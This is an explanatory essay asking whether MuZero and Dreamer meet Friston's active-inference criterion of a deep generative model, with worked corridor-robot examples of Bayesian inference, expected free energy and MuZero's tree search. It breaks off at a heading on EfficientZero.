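# Do MuZero and Dreamer Have Deep Generative Models in the Sense of Active Inference?

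## The question and the concepts it needs

MuZero and Dreamer are computer programs that learn by trial and error. Both play games, and Dreamer also controls simulated robots. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level without being given the rules. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third version of Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human play to copy. Both programs learn a world model, which predicts what follows from their actions, and use it to work out the consequences of actions they have not taken.

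Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as approximate Bayesian inference under a single model of the world. Its best-known proponent, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, drew on it in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018) to propose that a mind comes into being when a system's model has "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth". Roughly, this means that the model covers the future consequences of what the system could do.

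Friston had living things and a particular kind of mathematical model in mind, while engineers built MuZero and Dreamer to score well. The two descriptions sound alike, so on a quick reading both programs seem to qualify. Whether they have the kind of model Friston described depends on how the programs are structured, not on whether he is right about minds.

### Agents, rewards and models

Both programs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. For example, a delivery robot with a low battery might reach a fork in an office corridor, with a charger out of sight around a bend at the end of one arm. At each moment the robot receives an observation (the camera image) and takes an action (turn left, turn right, go forward). It also receives a reward, a single number that measures how well it is doing.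 The reward might be 1 for the move that brings it to the charger and 0 for every other move. *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (Hamrick, 2019) defines the state as the full description of the situation, so the state includes whatever the camera misses. The charger's location is part of the state, but the image may reveal nothing about it. Researchers call a problem partially observable when the observations can leave out part of the state in this way.

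Rewards often come late, so the agent needs to estimate the value of its current state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each move of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9, a charger the robot reaches on its third move is worth 0.81 at the fork, and one it reaches on its sixth move is worth about 0.59. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule from states to actions, such as "at this fork, with a low battery, turn left". The agent aims to learn a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

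A model-free agent learns its values or its policy directly from experience. After a few hundred trips, such a robot has learned a high value for turning left at this fork, so it turns left without representing what lies down the left arm. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions lead to and uses the predictions to compute its choices. If a caretaker moves the charger to the right arm, the model-free robot keeps walking to the empty spot until its value for turning left has fallen, whereas the model-based robot can correct one prediction and recompute its choices. Similarly, Oh (2026) argues in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that an agent that has learned how its environment behaves can keep that knowledge when the goal changes.

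Such a model could predict camera images, but this takes a lot of computation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues consider planning pixel by pixel intractable in large problems. Many agents instead compress their observations into a latent state, an internal vector that summarises the situation, and their models predict the next latent state from the current one. For the robot, this vector might encode its position, its battery level and a guess about the charger, although the numbers in a learned latent state rarely correspond to such readable quantities.

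A rollout is a sequence produced by running the model forward under chosen actions, without new observations. Oh uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and "trajectory" for sequences of real interaction. At the fork, the robot can make one rollout for "left, forward, forward" and another for "right, forward, forward", then compare the predicted rewards without moving.

### Generative models and active inference

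A world model in this sense can be any device that makes useful predictions. Active inference requires something more specific. A generative model, by the definition in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. With o for an observation and s for a hidden state,

p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s)

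The factor p(o|s) is the observation likelihood, the probability of each observation in each hidden state. p(s) is the prior, the probability of each hidden state before the observation arrives. Such a model is "generative" because one can produce artificial data by drawing a state from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood for that state.

Some invented numbers show what the formula does. Suppose the charger stands in the left arm on 70% of days. Its lamp throws a glow that the robot can see from the fork, and on 80% of days the glow falls on the wall on the charger's own side (a glass door reflects it across on the others). Multiplying prior by likelihood fills in the joint distribution:

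| | Glow on left wall | Glow on right wall |
|---|---|---|
| Charger in left arm | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Charger in right arm | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Perception, on this account, means inferring the cause of an observation. A glow on the left wall has a total probability of 0.62, of which 0.56 comes from the charger being on the left, so the robot should now be about 90% confident that the charger is in the left arm. A glow on the right wall would make it only 63% confident that the charger is in the right arm, because the prior favors the left.

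The catch is the total. To get 0.62 the robot had to add up every hidden state that could have produced the glow. With two states that is trivial, and with the states behind a stream of camera images it is hopeless. Active inference therefore uses an approximation from statistics. The agent holds a provisional distribution q(s) over hidden states and adjusts it to lower the variational free energy, which van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, write as

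F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

with the sum running over hidden states. F never falls below the surprise of the observation, −ln p(o), and it equals the surprise exactly when q is the correct posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. A robot that saw the glow on the left and stayed at fifty-fifty would have a free energy of about 1.00. Moving to the correct 90–10 split brings it down to 0.48, the surprise itself. So the agent can improve its beliefs by lowering F without ever computing the impossible total.

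None of this yet involves time or action. A model made only of p(o|s) and p(s) treats successive moments as unrelated, as Kenny (2025) notes in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, and an agent cannot anticipate anything with it. The remedy is a transition probability: the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. Over three moments and two actions, the model becomes

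p(o₁, o₂, o₃, s₁, s₂, s₃ | a₁, a₂) = p(s₁) p(o₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) p(o₂|s₂) × p(s₃|s₂, a₂) p(o₃|s₃)

and each further moment adds one more transition and one more likelihood. The actions stand to the right of the bar, so the same model gives a different distribution over futures for "left, forward" than for "right, forward". Some versions go further and put the plan itself inside the model. In *Model Reduction Through Progressive Latent Space Pruning in Deep Active Inference*, for instance, the joint distribution covers observations, states and plans, with a prior over the plans, so that choosing what to do becomes one more inference about an unknown.

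The active inference literature calls such a plan a "policy", by which it usually means a sequence of actions ("left, forward, forward"). In reinforcement learning, a policy is instead a rule for choosing an action in any state.

To choose among plans, the agent predicts the hidden states that each plan would lead to, uses the likelihood to convert these into predicted observations, and scores the observations against its preferences. The usual score is the expected free energy. A plan scores well if the agent expects to observe what it prefers, and also if it expects the observations to reduce its uncertainty. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through an example similar to the corridor. A simulated agent starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other, and it does not know which is which. A fourth location holds a cue that shows which arm has the reward,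 but no reward of its own. The agent scores all sixteen two-move plans and picks one at random, with better-scoring plans more likely to be picked. Plans that begin with the cue receive about 30% of the probability, compared with 27% for those that begin with a given arm and 15% for those that begin by staying put. Once the agent has read "right" at the cue, the right arm gets 52% and the left arm 8%.

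Advocates of active inference, such as Friston and colleagues, emphasize the difference between a value function, which scores states of the world, and expected free energy, which scores an agent's beliefs about those states and so can reward gaining information. But Friston and colleagues are explicitly drawing a contrast with model-free reinforcement learning. MuZero and Dreamer are both model-based, so we can conclude little about either from this contrast.

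Researchers in the field also disagree about some parts of the theory. Friston and colleagues treat preferences as prior beliefs, while van Oostrum and colleagues keep them in a distribution separate from the generative model. Kenny drops expected free energy and derives both perception and action from a single measure of the mismatch between two distributions. All of them keep the generative model, with its likelihood over observations, so it is a fairer thing to look for in MuZero and Dreamer than any one scoring formula.

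### Two meanings of "deep"

The phrase "deep generative model" has a settled meaning in machine learning that differs from Friston's. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, and engineers call a network deep when it has many layers. Hamrick describes "deep" reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning in which neural networks approximate functions such as the policy. A deep generative model in this sense is a generative model built from deep networks. A standard example is a program that produces photographs of imaginary faces. It may have a hundred layers, but it does not represent time or action.

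In active inference, "deep" describes what the model covers. Friston uses "thick" and "deep" almost interchangeably for models that extend into the future and the past, and also applies "deep" to models with several levels that change at different speeds. The title of *Deep temporal models and active inference*, a 2017 paper by Friston, Rosch and colleagues, uses the word in its active inference sense. The maze agent has some depth in Friston's sense because it looks two moves ahead and distinguishes sixteen plans. It has none in the engineers' sense, since its model consists of a few small tables with no neural network.

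The term "deep active inference" adds to the confusion, because it generally means active inference carried out with neural networks, which is "deep" in the engineers' sense. MuZero and Dreamer both use deep networks. The network that turns MuZero's observations into a latent state has sixteen residual blocks, each made of several layers, but their number has no bearing on whether MuZero meets Friston's criterion.

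### Where the two agents are open to dispute

MuZero uses a learned model to search through possible future actions before it acts. The model predicts rewards, values and a policy. Dreamer learns a model that can also reconstruct its observations, and it uses rollouts of that model to improve its policy. A strict reader of Friston could object to something in each description.

MuZero seems to lack the likelihood, p(o|s), that a generative model needs. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that its latent state does not have to match the true state of the environment or hold the information needed to reconstruct an observation. A corridor robot built this way could predict that "left, forward, forward" ends in a reward of 1 without predicting what its camera would show on the way. Hamrick had already made the general point that latent states shaped by reward may be useless for predicting observations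 and still work well for planning, because a reward is only a single number. One reply is that a reward also reaches the agent from outside, so it might count as a very limited kind of observation. Whether that reply works depends on what the likelihood is for.

Dreamer has a decoder, a network that reconstructs observations from latent states, so this objection does not apply to it. The difficulty is when Dreamer uses its rollouts. Hafner and colleagues use them to train the policy, and when Dreamer acts it follows that policy "without lookahead planning". The robot could spend the night simulating thousands of trips down both arms, then turn left as soon as it reaches the fork in the morning. It compared the two arms overnight, but at the fork it computes nothing about the right one. Hamrick calls this background planning, where the model serves only to train a policy, and distinguishes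 it from decision-time planning, where the agent uses the model while deciding. Friston writes of a system that can simulate several futures under different actions and select the action with the least surprising outcome. That description easily fits decision-time planning, but it fits the robot at the fork only if the simulations it ran overnight count.

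## What active inference means by a deep generative model

Late in his paper, Friston describes a system that simulates several futures and selects the least surprising one. He reaches this description through a series of premises, some much stronger than others.

### From lasting to planning

Friston begins with what it takes for anything to last. A drop of oil in a cup of water can still be found and measured after three minutes, whereas a drop of ink will have dispersed. Anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states, as a heart does with every beat. These states are probable for the system, and improbable states are surprising in the technical sense, so lasting amounts to keeping surprise low. In Bayesian statistics, low surprise is the same as strong evidence for a model. Friston concludes that we can describe every lasting system as inferring the causes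 of what acts on it from outside.

Almost everything passes this test. Friston applies it even to natural selection, because the equation that describes how traits spread through a population has the same form as the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. Since this premise doesn't distinguish minds from oil drops, a reader who doubts that oil drops infer anything can still follow the rest of the argument.

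Some systems act on the world and also infer what their actions will bring about. Because consequences come after actions, these systems need a model of the future. The robot at the fork can react to a glow on the wall without one, but it needs one to infer that turning left will bring it to the charger.

Friston adds that the present must fall within the period such a model covers, so that the system can revise its beliefs about the past as well as predict the future. For instance, a robot that finds the left arm empty could infer that the glow it saw earlier was a reflection in the glass door. This step is weaker than the one before it, because a model that started at the present moment would still allow planning. In practice, most planning models do cover some of the past, because an agent with a limited view usually needs its past observations to work out where it is, but having a model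 of the future doesn't itself require this.

According to Friston, a system with a model of the future uses it to select the actions after which it expects the least surprise. He argues by contradiction that a system must keep surprise low to last, so one that selected other actions could not exist. This shows only that systems that last act in ways that keep surprise low. A virus does this too, without predicting anything, so we cannot infer from a system's success that it has a model of the future. We have to examine how it works inside, which is easier with a computer program than with an animal.

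The last two premises concern choice. The further a model looks ahead, the more possible outcomes it contains, which Friston pictures as the leaves of a decision tree. With three possible moves at every step, the robot has 3 possible plans one step ahead, 9 two steps ahead and 59,049 ten steps ahead. It can carry out only one of them, so something has to select it. According to Friston, in a mind this selection happens inside the system.

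### Viruses, vegans and natural selection

Friston illustrates the difference with a virus and a vegan, both of which infer in his broad sense. The virus responds to its surroundings in ways that help it persist because many variants that responded differently disappeared. It does not represent what would happen if it did something else. A vegan reading a menu can consider what each dish would involve and order accordingly.

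Natural selection is a harder case because it does generate alternatives and keep the successful ones, over very long periods. Friston excludes it for two reasons. First, it lowers surprise, which here means raising fitness, but it does not lower expected surprise, because nothing in the process works out what fitness would result from evolving one way or another. Second, it selects among separate organisms that exist and compete in the present, whereas a mind selects among futures simulated within one system, and the futures it rejects never happen. He calls this difference the "locus of selection".

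The same contrast arises in engineering. Someone who builds a hundred robots with different fixed habits, tests them and keeps the best one is selecting among systems, whereas a robot that simulates a hundred routes and takes the best one does the selecting itself.

Friston also offers the rule of thumb that creatures with deep models return to their characteristic states over longer cycles. He drinks a latte in the same park every morning and goes to midnight mass every Christmas, whereas a virus is unlikely to last long enough to have annual habits. This would work badly as a test, because an oak, which nobody thinks plans ahead, comes into leaf every spring for centuries.

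Two of Friston's footnotes are more directly about reinforcement learning. In one, he distinguishes planning a sequence of actions from following a state-action policy, which is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. He notes that state-action policies can describe much of the behavior of *E. coli* and pigeons, but his own argument is about planning. In the other, he remarks that machine learning often optimizes policies with deep tree searches, which necessarily have a thick temporal span. So a search through possible futures seems close to what he has in mind, while a rule that only maps states to actions falls short of it. He does not discuss a rule that a system learned by simulating futures beforehand.

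### Temporal, counterfactual and hierarchical depth

Temporal depth is how far ahead a model predicts, and counterfactual depth is whether it represents what would follow from different actions. Friston holds that temporal depth necessarily brings counterfactual depth, because a longer future contains more possible outcomes. This is true of a model that includes the agent's own actions, but other models can predict far ahead without counterfactual depth. A tide table covers years and contains no alternatives. A weather service that runs fifty forecasts of the same week has fifty possible outcomes, but none depends on what the service does. A model can also have counterfactual depth with very little temporal depth, as when a robot compares ten actions by their immediate results.

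Hierarchical depth is the number of levels in a model, with higher levels changing more slowly. *Deep temporal models and active inference* compares the levels to the hands of a clock, where the second hand completes a full circle for each tick of the minute hand. The paper's main example is a simulated reader whose words are made of pictures of a bird, a cat and seeds, arranged in a square. The word is "flee" if the bird is next to the cat, "feed" if the bird is next to the seeds, and "wait" if the bird and seeds are diagonal to each other. The reader knows six possible sentences of four words each, and has to classify the one it is reading as happy or sad. The lower level of its model tracks the current word and where the eye is pointing. The upper level tracks the sentence and the reader's place in it. For every step at the upper level, the lower level runs through a series of eye movements,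 and the reader's beliefs about the sentence shape what it expects to see in the next word.

This reader has two levels, but its plans differ only in the next action. At the upper level it can move on to the next word, answer "happy" or answer "sad", and at the lower level it chooses where to look next. The maze agent of van Oostrum and colleagues uses a single-level model to compare sixteen two-move plans. "Deep" in the title of the reading paper therefore refers mainly to fast processes nested within slow ones, rather than to long sequences of imagined actions.

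In living things, hierarchical depth and temporal thickness probably go together. Blood sugar rises only minutes or hours after a meal, so an animal that ate only when its blood sugar was dangerously low would often eat too late. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, suggest that animals overcame this problem by evolving levels on top of simple reflexes, with each higher level predicting longer sequences of events. Friston says that hierarchical depth and temporal thickness "usually" correspond, and suggests that anatomists could estimate the thickness of a brain's model by counting its levels. Some papers treat the terms as equivalent. For example, *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, which uses the same kind of model, explains "deep temporal" as "hierarchical".

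We cannot assume the same correspondence between hierarchical and temporal depth in an engineered system. A program can run a single-level model forward for fifty steps, or use a model with several levels to predict one step ahead. Friston states his criterion in terms of temporal thickness and counterfactual depth, and treats hierarchy only as the usual way of achieving them.

### Seth's counterfactual richness

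The neuroscientist Anil Seth had already used counterfactuals to explain a different aspect of consciousness, why perceived objects seem real. Someone looking at a tomato seems to be aware of a solid object with a back, although no light from the back reaches the eye. In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014), Seth proposed that the generative model behind perception predicts how the sensory input would change under many possible actions, even if the person performs none of them. For example, it may predict that leaning left would bring more of that side into view, and that picking the tomato up would reveal the stalk. A model that contains many such predictions is counterfactually rich, and according to Seth this richness determines how real the object seems. In synesthesia, by contrast, a printed letter may make someone see a color that typically does not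 seem to be part of the world. Seth hypothesized that the model behind the color is counterfactually poor.

Critics pointed to the clear blue sky, which seems perfectly real even though one can do little to change how it looks except close one's eyes or look away. In a reply to the philosopher Wanja Wiese, Seth conceded that the model behind such an experience is probably shallow and poor. But he distinguished lacking the presence of solid objects, as the sky does, from feeling unreal. An afterimage feels unreal because it moves with the eyes, which violates the predictions that hold for things in the world. The model predicts so little about the sky that eye movements cannot contradict much. The reply seems fair, but it means that richness explains the experience of objects rather than the sense of reality in general.

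Friston cites Seth but suggests that Seth may be using "counterfactual" broadly, for rival hypotheses about the present state of affairs. Friston limits his own use to "what has not *yet* happened", which is narrower than the everyday sense. A robot that works out what would have happened if it had turned right yesterday is reasoning counterfactually in the everyday sense, but to do so in Friston's sense it has to be considering a turn it could still take.

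However, Seth's 2014 theory and Friston's argument are closer than Friston's remark implies, since both are about the results of possible actions. They differ in what the predictions are for. Seth needs predictions about a wide range of actions over a very short time, since a glance around the side of the tomato takes half a second, while Friston needs predictions that reach far enough ahead for planning. Seth also defines richness in terms of sensory input, so a model that predicted how good each action would turn out, but nothing about what the agent would see, would not be rich at all in his sense.

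### The discrete model

Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2014) pointed out in a commentary, *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models*, that Seth's proposal lacked a detailed mathematical account. Work on active inference offers one way to fill in the mathematics. It mostly uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which time advances in steps, states and observations come from finite lists, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. By convention, researchers store the model's parameters in four arrays labeled A, B, C and D.

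In the smallest useful example, a robot is in one of two states, on its charger or just off it. Its charging light is somewhat unreliable, and the robot can stay or move.

| Array | What it contains | Values for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A (likelihood) | Probability of each observation in each state | Light on: 0.9 when on the charger, 0.1 when off it |
| B (transitions) | Probability of each next state, given the state and the action | Stay: no change. Move: from off to on with probability 0.8, from on to off with probability 1 |
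| C (preferences) | Distribution over observations that the agent prefers | Light on 0.9, light off 0.1 |
| D (initial states) | Probability of each state at the start | 0.5 each |

The robot checks the light, and it is off. D gives even odds of being on or off the charger, and under A the light is nine times as likely to be unlit off the charger as on it, so the robot should be 90% confident that it is off the charger. It then uses B to predict where each action would lead. If it stays, the chance of being on the charger remains 10%. If it moves, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. It applies A again to turn these predicted states into predicted observations: the light would be on with probability 0.18 after staying and about 0.68 after moving. It then compares these probabilities with its preferences in C. The mismatch, which is one component of expected free energy, is 1.44 for staying and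 0.19 for moving, so the robot should move.

The robot has to predict observations only because its preferences are about observations. If an engineer defined its preferences over states instead, the robot would still need A, or something like it, to use the light to infer where it is.

This model has temporal depth because the robot can look two steps ahead by applying B twice. It has counterfactual depth because the robot can compare four plans, given two possible actions at each step. "Move, stay" ends on the charger with a probability of 72%, compared with 22% for "move, move", because a second move takes the robot off the charger if the first one succeeded. A robot that looked only one step ahead could not tell these two plans apart. If the robot could only stay, it would have no alternative plans to compare, however many times it applied B.

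In a model with several levels, each level has its own arrays, and D connects the levels. In *Deep temporal models and active inference*, the state of the upper level determines, through D, the probable starting state of the level below. Preferences can be as simple as the robot's. The simulated reader's only preference is to avoid giving a wrong answer, which its C array encodes as an expectation of being right more than fifty times as often as wrong. This is enough to keep it looking at letters until it is fairly sure of the sentence.

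Models of real psychological experiments can be almost as small as the charger example. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) reimplements a model of binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and the viewer experiences the two in alternation instead of mixed. For each eye, the hidden state has two values, picture or blank. While the agent attends to an eye, A assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the right and wrong observation. While it attends to the other eye, both probabilities are 0.5, so the observation carries no information. The B array gives each state only about a 69% chance of persisting from one step to the next, so an agent that is 70% sure of a picture when it turns its attention away should be 58% sure after one step and 53% sure after two. The longer the agent neglects an eye, the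 more information it can gain by attending to it again, until its attention switches back. When the researchers made one eye's input less precise, the agent spent much longer attending to the other, which matches a well-established finding about human viewers.

### Beliefs that can inform a choice

Friston and Seth both co-wrote that paper, which addresses a narrower question than Friston did in 2018. He asked which systems have minds, whereas Whyte and colleagues ask which of a system's beliefs make up the contents of its consciousness. They assume that these contents correspond to inferred hidden states, so what someone experiences cannot change unless a belief about those states changes. Beliefs could still change without any change in experience, so they need a further criterion to pick out the conscious ones.

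In all the models Whyte and colleagues review, the beliefs that best match conscious experience drive the choice among policies (here, sequences of actions), and in particular the choice of what to report. Someone who has to say whether a shape appeared on a screen is choosing between mutually exclusive answers, so the model behind the answer needs discrete alternatives. The brain's fast, continuous estimates of things such as contrast and motion can drive reflexes but cannot support this kind of choice. The highest levels of the model change too slowly to match the flow of experience. Whyte and colleagues therefore locate conscious access at the boundary where continuous estimates become discrete beliefs. On their account, a conscious belief must change slowly enough to abstract from moment-to-moment changes in sensation, and it must be precise enough to distinguish one possible state of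 the world from another. It must also be able to inform the choice among policies, even if it doesn't do so on a given occasion.

For the corridor robot, the criterion would exclude the flickering brightness values from the camera. The belief that the charger is in the left arm meets the criterion at 90% confidence but not at 50%, because at 50% it doesn't favor either turn.

The evidence comes from simulations of brain recordings. An earlier model by two of the same researchers reproduced the P3b, a late brain wave that often accompanies reports of having seen something. The model had two levels, and the upper one reached far enough ahead in time to plan a report. It predicted that the P3b would be smaller when people correctly expected what they saw, and Whyte and colleagues cite an independent experiment that confirmed this. They also ran a new simulation of hearing during sleep. Making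 the upper level's transitions less precise nearly eliminated its response to violations of a long-running pattern of tones, but left the lower level's response to a single odd tone intact. Sleeping people show the same combination. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation does not explain why sleepers lose consciousness.

These results support the models as descriptions of the human brain. The further claim, that access happens at the boundary between continuous and discrete, is weaker. Whyte and colleagues present it as an inference to the best explanation, not a consequence of the mathematics of active inference. They consider their condition necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, but take no position on systems very different from us. Like Friston, they hold that a conscious belief must be able to guide a choice between alternatives. Their account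 requires looking only far enough ahead to include something like a report.

### How much depth is enough?

None of these papers specifies how far ahead a model must reach or how many alternatives it must contain. Friston is inconsistent about whether both are necessary. His abstract joins the two with an "or", but his conclusion describes thickness and depth as the basis for inferences about the counterfactual consequences of action. The rest of the paper favors requiring both. Temporal thickness alone would be too weak a criterion for a mind, since even a tide table predicts far ahead.

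Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference I*, come closest to a measure of depth. They describe it as the length of time and the number of possible trajectories that an agent can consider, and they define consciousness operationally as planning with such depth. (The paper's main thesis is that the brain relies on quantum processes, but the definition does not depend on it.) They require the agent to consider an extended stretch of possible action rather than a single time step, and to run its simulations within a few hundred milliseconds. The second requirement limits computing time, not how far ahead the agent must plan. Anything beyond one step seems to satisfy the first. If so, the two-state robot passes when it compares its four plans, but the simulated reader, whose plans differ only in the next action, might fail.

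It seems better to treat depth as a matter of degree, because any threshold set high enough to avoid crediting the charging robot with a mind would be arbitrary. The sources offer some support for this. Friston suggests that the thickness of a person's model varies with sleep and waking, and that people lose consciousness when it becomes as thin as a virus's. Whyte and colleagues deny that there is a hard threshold for access and expect the threshold to vary with the task. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much depth an agent has, and of what kind, than whether it has any, because almost anything that plans has some.

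Friston's criterion also combines requirements that an agent can meet or fail independently, so it helps to separate them. Three things can stay out of the list. Hierarchical depth is a common means to temporal depth rather than a requirement of its own. Self-maintenance, where Friston's argument starts, concerns the kind of thing that has the model rather than the model itself. He also thinks that self-consciousness requires a model that distinguishes oneself from others, but this goes beyond his proposal about when a mind comes into being. That leaves four conditions:

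1. **A generative model of observations.** The model must have both a likelihood over observations and a prior, as in the definition in Friston's own glossary.

2. **Temporal depth.** The model must reach beyond the present, into the future and, if Friston is right, into the past as well. An agent can have more or less of it.

3. **Comparison of alternative actions.** The model must predict different futures for different actions that the agent could still take, and the agent must evaluate more than one of them. Predicting only the results of the action it is about to perform would not be enough. This also comes in degrees.

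4. **Use of that comparison in selecting action.** What the agent does must depend on how the alternatives compared, and the selection must take place within the agent. A robot that imagined both arms of the corridor and then turned left by reflex would satisfy the third condition and fail this one. Friston's wording does not settle how close in time the comparison and the action have to be.

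## How MuZero learns and searches its model

MuZero is the successor to AlphaZero, another DeepMind program that plays the same three board games. AlphaZero looks ahead with a perfect simulator, which supplies the position after each move, the legal moves and whether the game has ended. MuZero uses a learned model instead. It can still check which moves are legal in the current position, but not in the positions it predicts during search. All its predictions about the consequences of a move come from the learned model, so this is the only part of MuZero that could be a generative model.

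### Three functions

The model consists of three neural networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues train together:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The subscript t counts real moments and the superscript k counts imagined steps.

The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a latent state. In Atari video games, it takes in the last 32 screens and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action in these games doesn't always have a visible effect. In chess, it takes in the last 100 positions, which MuZero needs to predict draws. For Atari, the latent state is a six-by-six grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 numbers in total, compared with about 885,000 in the screens.

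The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and an action, and returns a reward and the next latent state. The corridor robot could apply g to its latent state at the fork and the action "left", then apply g again to the resulting latent state and the action "forward", without using any new observations. The function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state.

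The prediction function, f, takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. The policy (in the reinforcement learning sense) is a probability for each action, such as 60% for left and 40% for right.

None of the three functions turns a latent state back into an observation. The search can also break the rules of the game, because it excludes illegal moves only for the first move and can continue past checkmate. This does little harm in practice, because the policy network soon gives almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games, and the model is trained to keep the value constant once a game is over.

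### What the model learns from

As MuZero plays, it stores its observations, actions and rewards, along with the results of its searches. For training, it picks a moment from a stored game, computes the latent state at that moment, and applies g five times, using the five actions it really took. At each step it compares the model's outputs with three targets. The loss, which training reduces, is

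L = Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the steps, each ℓ measures the mismatch between a target and an output, and the last term discourages large network weights.

| Output | Target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, r | u, the reward received | The environment |
| Value, v | z, an estimate of the total reward to come | Board games: the final result. Atari: the next ten rewards, plus the value that MuZero's own search gave the state after them |
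| Policy, p | π, how often the search tried each action | MuZero's own search |

In Atari the value target is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

with ν for the value from the search and a discount factor γ of 0.997. After ten steps the search value still counts for 97% of its size, so in a game with rare rewards the target is mostly MuZero's own estimate. In board games no reward arrives before the end, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term. The only fact from outside that the board-game model learns to predict is who won.

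MuZero can learn from its own estimates because the search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than those of the policy network it started from, and because real rewards and results keep correcting the values. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network on Ms. Pacman without search, using a standard model-free method, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network, and these new searches supply the policy target in 80% of its training updates.

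MuZero's loss has no term for observations or for the true state of the game, so the latent state has, in Schrittwieser and colleagues' words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Researchers call a model trained this way value-equivalent.

In Atari, the model outputs a probability distribution over rewards, represented by the integers from −300 to 300 on a compressed scale. This is partly a way of encoding numbers, since a definite target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. MuZero averages the distribution before using it, so the search does not account for how uncertain a reward is.

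### Searching the model

MuZero chooses a move with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one latent state at a time. The root is the current latent state, and each branch is an action. In each simulation, the search follows branches down from the root until it takes an action it has not yet tried from that state. It then applies g and f once to add a new latent state, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update its estimates for every action along the path.

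At each state on the way down, the search picks the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return of the simulations that took action a from state s, where a return is the sum of the discounted rewards and the discounted value at the end of the path. P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network assigns to action a in state s. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken action a from s, and N(s) is the total for all actions from s. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The first term favors actions that have led to high returns, and the second favors actions that have a high probability under the policy network but that the search has rarely tried.

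Suppose the corridor robot searches this way at the fork after a caretaker has moved the charger to the right arm. Its policy network still leans towards the old location, with 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. The discount factor is 0.9. (MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, which this example leaves out.)

In the first simulation, neither action has been visited, so both scores are zero, and we assume the policy network's preference breaks the tie. The robot applies g to "left" and gets a reward of 0 and a new latent state, and f assigns that state a value of 0.1. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

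In the second simulation, left scores 0.09 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.465, and right scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.5, so the search tries right. The reward is again 0, but f gives the new latent state a value of 0.6, so the return is 0.54.

In the third simulation, N(s) is 2, and its square root is about 1.41. Left now scores 0.62 and right scores 0.89, so the search goes right again. It has already evaluated the state there, so it picks a further action, either "forward" or "back". Neither has any visits, so it picks "forward", to which the policy network gives the higher probability. The model predicts that this move earns a reward of 1 at the charger and that no reward follows. The return from the fork is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which raises the average for right to 0.72.

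| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.465 | 0.50 | Right | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.89 | Right, forward | 0.90 |

The search has now tried left once and right twice. MuZero picks its real action at random in proportion to these counts, so the robot would turn right with probability 67%. For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues make the choice less random as training goes on by raising the counts to a higher power. Squaring the counts would increase the probability of turning right to 80%, and the fourth power, which they use last, would increase it to 94%.

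The same counts become a training target for the policy network, which gave left a probability of 60% at the fork and will be trained towards 33%. The average return of the three simulations, 0.51, is also used in the value targets of earlier states. If those targets were computed only one step ahead, the state just before the fork would get a target of 0.9 × 0.51, or about 0.46. So comparing left and right affects both what the robot does now and the policy network it starts from next time.

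A real search is much larger. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games, which takes about a tenth of a second, and 50 in Atari, where there are at most 18 actions to choose from. In training, the model only follows actions that MuZero really took, but the search also applies the model to many actions that MuZero never tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's predictions get worse as the actions become less familiar.

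### EfficientZero ties predictions to later observations

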